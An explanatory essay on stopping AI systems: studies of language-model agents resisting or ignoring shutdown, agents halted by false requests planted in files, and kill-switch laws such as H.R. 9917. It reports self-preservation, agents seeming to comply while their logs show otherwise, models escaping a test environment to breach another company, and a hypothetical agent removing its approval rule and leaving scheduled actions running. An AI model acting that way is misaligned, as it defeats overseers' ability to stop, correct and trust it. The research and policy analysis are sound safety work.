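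In practice, these designs differ in whether they give an agent a reason to repair a broken stop button. The uncertain robot with p at 0.9 expects a utility of 9 with a perfect human at the switch and 7 without one, so it would give up as much as 2 to have the switch repaired. An agent built on utility indifference would give up nothing. Neither safe interruptibility nor Thornley's gaps in preference give an agent any reason to repair it. The off-switch game comes closest to the active cooperation that Soares and colleagues wanted, but it depends the most on the agent's beliefs being right.

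### Whether present models accept shutdown

Today's agents are mostly large language models connected to software tools. Neth points out that nothing in their design obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected value, so the theorems don't predict what they will do. Researchers have to test them, and since 2025 several groups have found that some models interfere with shutdown in experiments.

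Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the most disputed tests. They gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and announced a shutdown partway through. By Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

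Google DeepMind researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied that the instructions were unclear because they gave the models a task to finish but little guidance on how to comply with the shutdown. When the instructions explained how to comply, resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. Thorstad largely accepts this reading and adds that the experiment involved one harmless task, so it can't show how models would behave if continuing were catastrophic. Zhang and colleagues, however, conclude from the wider evidence that clearer instructions reduce self-preservation "at most partly".

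Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested one likely source of confusion, which is that an agent can't always tell whether a shutdown request comes from its operator or from an intruder. They inserted six kinds of request at various points in recorded programming work and gave seven newer models a way to check the sender's digital signature. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of requests in one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent in another and 1.4 per cent in real developers' sessions. They also ran the two sets of tasks without the signature check. The results for the second set, Terminal-Bench 2, show how much it matters:

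| Model | Non-compliance with check | Non-compliance without check | Stops on planted requests, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The last column shows how often each model, working without a signature check, wrongly stopped on false requests that the researchers had hidden in files and query results. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with nearly all genuine requests but also stopped on most of the false ones, so anyone who could get it to read their text could halt its work. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false requests but, without the check, also ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. These results are an example of Neth's noisy signal, and for most of the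 models, verifying the sender did more to secure compliance than any reasonable amount of caution could.

Unclear authority doesn't explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures, or just under 1 per cent of all requests, came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of the models' stated reasons were that the task came first or was nearly finished. These may not be the real causes, but they fit the example of the parcel-sorting agent better than they fit a misunderstanding.

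Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates when they left the decision to the agent. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person asks an agent to deal with a matter that affects the agent itself, such as accepting a shutdown, reporting its own fault or giving up access to a system. Across fifteen models, agents showed self-preservation in 26 per cent of episodes, ranging from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition of self-preservation is broad and includes arguing and delaying, but in 70 per cent of the episodes that met it, the person did not get the outcome they needed.

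Self-preservation blocked the outcome in 24 per cent of episodes when the agent faced deletion, but in only 12 per cent when it faced restriction. Unclear wording alone would not obviously produce that difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in the two studies also suggest that an explicit order is much safer than a request that leaves the agent to judge whether to stop.

Operators can't rely on an agent's own account of whether it has complied. In 43 per cent of the self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, and only the record of its actions showed that it hadn't. Low failure rates in tests may also understate how often a model fails in use, because it may behave better when it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges recognised tests built from real developers' conversations less often than tests built from standard benchmarks.

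Even taken at face value, a failure rate of 3.6 per cent would only qualify a stop for SIL 1, the lowest grade for industrial safety systems. Present models mostly stop when a verified operator tells them to, so an orderly shutdown is usually possible. For the remaining cases, the operator needs a stop that works from outside the agent, as Carey's automatic one does, and that the agent cannot change.

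## Emergency shutdown laws for the most powerful AI systems

A company that serves a large AI model over the internet can already stop an agent from outside by shutting down the model that runs it. Several American bills would legally require companies to maintain that ability, and some proposals would also let officials order them to use it.

### What prompted the proposals

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and breached another company, the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. Other developers then reported their own incidents. By November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to "dozens of recent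 incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted AI development paused.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the most detailed of the shutdown bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Lieu said the bill was necessary to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

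### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security power over AI systems and companies that meet two conditions. First, developing the system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing, priced at U.S. cloud rates. Second, the company must offer the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' earnings. A start-up that spends $200 million on a model and earns $50 million from it would be exempt, as would a bank that uses a model only for its own work. A software firm that builds a product on another company's model could be covered if the product earns enough.

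Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce outputs;
- end users' access;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary must also consider requiring graduated measures for use when there is a credible risk of an incident. A company might slow the model, reduce its computing power, disable one capability, or move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. This sequence is sensible and resembles the smaller interventions that operators of physical machines need. However, the Secretary must also consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, and does not have to require any of these measures.

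The bill defines four kinds of covered incident, all of which must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The four kinds are:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
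- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the tuned values that make up the model.

A company would have 15 days after becoming aware of a covered incident to report it. If the Secretary determines that one has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The company must then preserve the weights and operating records, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. Officials must check this by audit, inspection or other means, and the Secretary must report to Congress.

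Preserving the weights makes the shutdown reversible and keeps the evidence. A stored model does nothing until someone runs it, so keeping the file doesn't have to prolong the emergency. The company has to guard the file, because a thief could run a stolen copy elsewhere.

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

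A company that defies an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring up to $2 million a day. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger penalty could far exceed the revenue it would lose by obeying. But if the system earns more than about $7.3 billion a year, the lost revenue would exceed the maximum fine. The Attorney General could still ask a court to compel the company to comply.

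One exception could undermine the duty to maintain a working shutdown mechanism. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose mechanism failed when the Secretary ordered its use might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the mechanism within a month. The bill also sets no maximum time for stopping a model. It requires companies to carry out the related duties "as soon as practicable", so inspectors have no fixed deadline to check.

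### Whether the July breach would have qualified

The July breach probably would not have allowed the Secretary to issue an order, for three reasons.

The first is the exclusion of structured testing. The breach began in a test, so OpenAI could argue that the whole event fell outside the definition. The Secretary could answer that Hugging Face's systems were not part of any test. That answer is reasonable for red-teaming, which the bill defines as taking place in a controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor ties to a controlled environment.

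The definition of loss of control also fits the breach badly. It requires a goal that the developer did not intend, but OpenAI said the evaluation prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation. Although OpenAI did not intend for the models to break into another company, a lawyer could argue that they were pursuing the assigned goal against the wrong target. The alternative is to show $100 million in economic damage, which might be impossible for a breach of one company.

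The last obstacle is that an unreleased model has no outside users and earns no revenue. The bill ties both to the technology in question, which weakens any argument by the Secretary that OpenAI is covered because of its other products.

These gaps exist because the bill was drafted before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before the disclosure. The Secretary could fix part of the problem, because the bill allows the definitions of covered companies and covered technology to be changed by rule. Congress would have to amend the definition of a covered incident, perhaps by excluding tests only while their effects remain inside the test environment.

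### California, Congress and the United Kingdom

California came close to passing a shutdown duty two years earlier. Its SB 1047 would have required large developers to be able to fully shut down their models, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. Developers would have needed this capability before they began training a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. On the same day, he signed a narrower law that expanded the state's assessment of the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure (Governor of California, 2024).

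The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto did not mention a kill switch. The report led to SB 53, signed in 2025, which focuses on transparency and incident reports. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. H.R. 9917 has no shorter deadline for urgent cases, even though officials can't order a shutdown in response to an incident until they know about it.

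Newsom returned to the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the vetoed bill. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including a switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would continually verify. The order did not itself require any company to install a switch.

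The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, go further than SB 1047. Companies would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that this power would cover systems that state officials deem dangerous. California could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

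None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Verification will take longer, because the state has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria and procedures for organisations that want to become verifiers.

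H.R. 9917 is one of several bills in Congress. *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also lists a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean among proposals to require kill switches. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett's (2026) *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Such a ban is meant to keep dangerous systems from being built, whereas a shutdown law deals with systems already in use.

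Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could limit what California does. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors said in a November summary that it would instead preserve more protective state laws, but revised bill text has not followed. The original bill doesn't list shutdown orders among the forbidden obligations, so California might keep the power to order a shutdown but lose the audits and reports it needs to use that power well.

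The British government has refused to create a shutdown power. The positions in early December 2026 were:

| Proposal | What it would do about shutdown | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Require developers to be able to shut models down | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Executive Order N-9-26, California | Seek recommendations on a verified switch | Recommendations delivered |
| November recommendations, California | Let the state order an emergency shutdown | Awaiting legislation |
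| H.R. 9917 | Let the Secretary of Homeland Security order one after an incident | In House committee |
| S. 5417 and the Kean bill | Require a kill switch | Not enacted |
| Sanders's bill | Ban superintelligent AI | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act | Set federal oversight rules that may displace state ones | Not enacted |
| United Kingdom | None | Government refused |

Lieu wants H.R. 9917 passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

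### Six places to stop an AI service

"Shutting down an AI" can mean several different things. An AI agent works in a loop. Its software, sometimes called a harness, sends the model a description of the task and the results so far. The model returns the next step, such as sending a message or running a program, and the harness carries it out and sends back the result. Breaking the loop at any point stops new steps, but different organisations control different points.

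Feldgoise and colleagues call each of these places an intervention level and point out that the organisation with technical control may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Almost every level also offers both a narrow action and a broad one. A typical arrangement looks like this:

| Level | Who usually controls it | Narrow action | Broad action | What else the broad action stops |
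|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Cancel one customer's access | Stop serving the model | Every product that relies on it |
| Agent software | The firm that makes or runs the agent | End one task | Disable the agent for all customers | Tasks the agent was doing properly |
| Cloud account | The cloud provider and the account holder | Stop one program | Suspend the account | The customer's websites and databases |
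| Network | Internet and cloud providers, or the victim's engineers | Block one address | Block many addresses | Unrelated services at those addresses |
| Chips | The data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect thousands | Other customers' computing |
| Data centre | The operator or electricity supplier | Close one hall | Cut all power | Everything in the building |

Cutting the power to one building may not shut down a large AI service, because the service runs many copies of a model in several buildings and its software may send requests elsewhere when one building fails. The developer can stop serving the model in all of them at once. However, an agent that loses access to one company's model may be able to continue with another's, if its harness supports both. In that case, someone has to stop the agent software or the account it runs in.

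The right level therefore depends on the incident. For a criminal misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues suggest blocking the person's address, restricting access to the model, or disconnecting chips. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader measures and much more coordination. H.R. 9917 would help less with the second case because the Secretary could order only the covered company to act, not an unrelated internet provider or electricity supplier.

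### One incident from detection to confirmation

Suppose a software firm sells a purchasing agent to 400 hospitals. The agent runs in the firm's cloud account and uses a large developer's model. At 2:00 one Sunday morning, one hospital's agent removes the rule that a person must approve cancellations and starts cancelling supply orders it rates as wasteful, at a rate of ten a minute.

At 2:40 a pharmacist looks for an expected delivery and finds that 400 orders have been cancelled from the hospital's own purchasing account. The cause could be a thief with a password, an ordinary software fault or the agent, and each would need a different response. The pharmacist calls the software firm, whose engineer compares the cancellations with the agent's records and finds that they match.

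The engineer ends the task at 3:10, after 700 cancellations. This is the narrowest action that stops the agent, and the agents at the other 399 hospitals keep running. But at 3:20 the engineer finds that agents at two more hospitals have removed the same rule. The firm can't quickly tell whether others have too, so it asks the developer to cancel the firm's access to the model. At 3:35 the agents stop in all 400 hospitals, and staff return to ordering by telephone.

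The incident isn't over, because nobody has confirmed that the cancellations have stopped. The developer sees no further requests from the firm, which shows only that the agents aren't reaching its model through the firm's account. The firm checks that its agents haven't switched to another model, and the cloud provider looks for programs the agents have left running. At 4:10 a supplier receives 60 more cancellations. An agent had scheduled them before the shutdown, and a program with no AI in it sent them on time. The engineer deletes the program, and the hospitals change their purchasing passwords. By 5:30 the suppliers have gone more than an hour without a new cancellation, and the firm can reasonably report that the agents have stopped.

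More than half of the first agent's 70 minutes passed before anyone noticed the problem. An alert for any change to an approval rule could have saved nearly all of that time, whereas a faster shutdown would have saved little of it. The engineer also needed to know whom to call at the developer at three in the morning. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to establish the same things before ordering a shutdown: where the incident originates, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who controls that action, and how to verify the result.

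H.R. 9917 would count an agent's removal of its own approval rule as a loss of control if the agent was pursuing an unintended goal, even though the damage was far below $100 million. The developer would have to report the incident within 15 days of learning of it. A government order could have done little good in the first 95 minutes, because the Secretary would have had to learn of the incident, determine that it was covered, and consult two other officials. Government power would matter more if the firm or the developer refused to act, or if the companies involved blamed each other.

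### What a shutdown cannot reach

The 700 orders remain cancelled after the agents stop. Stopping a model prevents it from choosing further actions, but other people and systems can still carry out commands it has already issued. A bank may complete a payment, a colleague may act on an email, and a scheduled program will still run. The hospitals have to go through the cancellations one by one and ask suppliers to restore the orders, and some suppliers may already have sold the goods.

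Recovery depends on knowing what the agent did. An engineer who deletes the agent to be safe could also delete the only full list of its actions, so the bill has good reason to require that records be preserved. A company should also limit irreversible actions beforehand. If the purchasing system had held each cancellation for two hours before sending it, the hospital could have withdrawn all of the first 400 before any supplier saw them.

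A developer has even less power over copies of a model that it has released openly. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers without an account, so the developer can't cut off their access. It can only ask them to delete their copies. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99 per cent of them delete it, 100 people still have it, and any of them can make more copies.

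Most of these owners would fall outside H.R. 9917. A company that earns $500 million by hosting an open model could be covered and would then have to be able to stop its own service, but publishing a model's weights for download probably doesn't count as a hosted service or anything similar. The Secretary would have to consider how companies release weights when revising the definitions. Even under a broader definition, the developer would have no way to shut down downloaded copies, so officials would have to find the organisations that run them and approach their cloud or network providers, some of them abroad.

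TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* (2026) argues that a dangerous capability may already have spread by the time a government can halt a deployment, and that without technical means to enforce it, a legal kill switch is "a declaration rather than a control". This is a strong objection to relying on shutdown for open models, but a weaker one for models that only their developers run.

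### Who should give the order

The United States government has already caused two leading models to be shut down without a kill-switch law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

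According to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with concerns about Fable 5 had led to the order, but Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser at the National Security Council and State Department, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

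Supporters of legislation can cite this episode as a reason for a clear law. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. H.R. 9917 would list the covered incidents, require proportionality and a report to Congress, and provide a route to court. Commerce's June order would have been hard to justify under those terms unless a covered incident had happened first.

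However, the bill wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from using its older power to issue another export-control order, so an administration could use whichever law imposed fewer conditions. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued in October that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). A law meant to prevent arbitrary shutdowns would also need to limit the other powers the government could use to order them.

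Critics fear that the Secretary of Homeland Security, a presidential appointee, could use shutdown orders for political ends. In March, a judge in the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic found that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consult other officials but not to get their agreement, and an order can take effect without a judge's approval. The Secretary also decides the company's first appeal, and a company could lose weeks of business even if it later won in court.

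Supporters can fairly reply that an emergency power is useless if it must wait for a full hearing. But a law could let an official order an immediate stop that expires after, for example, 72 hours unless a court extends it. H.R. 9917 sets no expiry date for orders, which makes misuse more tempting and harder to correct.

A developer knows its system best and can shut it down fastest, but if the decision is left to the developer, it may wait too long because a shutdown would hurt its revenue and reputation. A state such as California could order a shutdown when the federal government doesn't. But if the developer couldn't quickly separate Californian users from others, the order could switch a model off for the whole country, much as a rule about foreigners cut off Americans in June. Lieu still wants federal rules to allow stricter state ones and, according to Broadband Breakfast, would reject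 a bill that prevented them.

### Acting too early, too late or without practice

The bill allows a shutdown order only after a listed incident has occurred, partly to prevent premature orders. This is also its main weakness as a safety measure. Even if a developer warned that its model was about to cause a disaster, the Secretary could not order a shutdown before a listed incident occurred. The company could still stop voluntarily, and its graduated measures might apply to a credible risk, but a company that disagreed about the danger could wait.

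But parts of the list set a very low bar, since interference with a shutdown instruction or concealment from a monitor counts even if it does no harm. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, models failed to comply with about 1 per cent of shutdown requests in real developers' sessions. If ordinary use produced failures at that rate, and stopping one task counted as shutting down the technology, a popular service could generate thousands of reportable incidents a day, and a Secretary who wanted to act against the company would always have grounds to do so. A better rule would cover both actual and imminent harm, but only if the harm is serious.

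Dependence on AI services makes any mistake more damaging. If a hospital, a bank and an electricity company all use the same model, one shutdown order affects all three, including customers with no connection to the incident. Supporters can point to the bill's graduated measures, its attention to critical infrastructure and its option of moving work to an earlier version. But an earlier version may share the fault that caused the incident, which makes it a doubtful backup. Essential services would be safer with a fallback that doesn't use the model, such as the telephone ordering in the hospital example, and with staff who have practised it.

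Some opponents, as in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), regard the switch itself as the danger. An intruder who gained control of a shutdown mechanism, or sent a convincing false order, could disable services across the country. But companies that host models can already turn them off, so some of that risk already exists. Under the bill, the Secretary orders the company to act and the company's staff operate the mechanism, so the government doesn't get remote control of it. The staff would still need a dependable way to check that an order was genuine, which the bill doesn't expressly require.

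The bill also doesn't require companies to test their shutdown mechanisms before an emergency. The audit comes after an order, and the standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary and could take up to 180 days after enactment to appear, compared with 90 days for the binding rules. Supporters could answer that the Secretary might add drills to the binding rules. California's proposal for ongoing verification is more convincing because it makes testing part of the duty from the start.

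The June shutdown showed that a cooperative developer can withdraw a model from all its users. It was only a partial test, because no agent was known to be at large and nobody had to trace leftover programs through other companies' systems. A useful drill would cover both situations. An inspector could plant a harmless test agent in a copy of a customer's system, ask the developer and cloud provider without warning to find and stop it, and record how long they took and what else they switched off.
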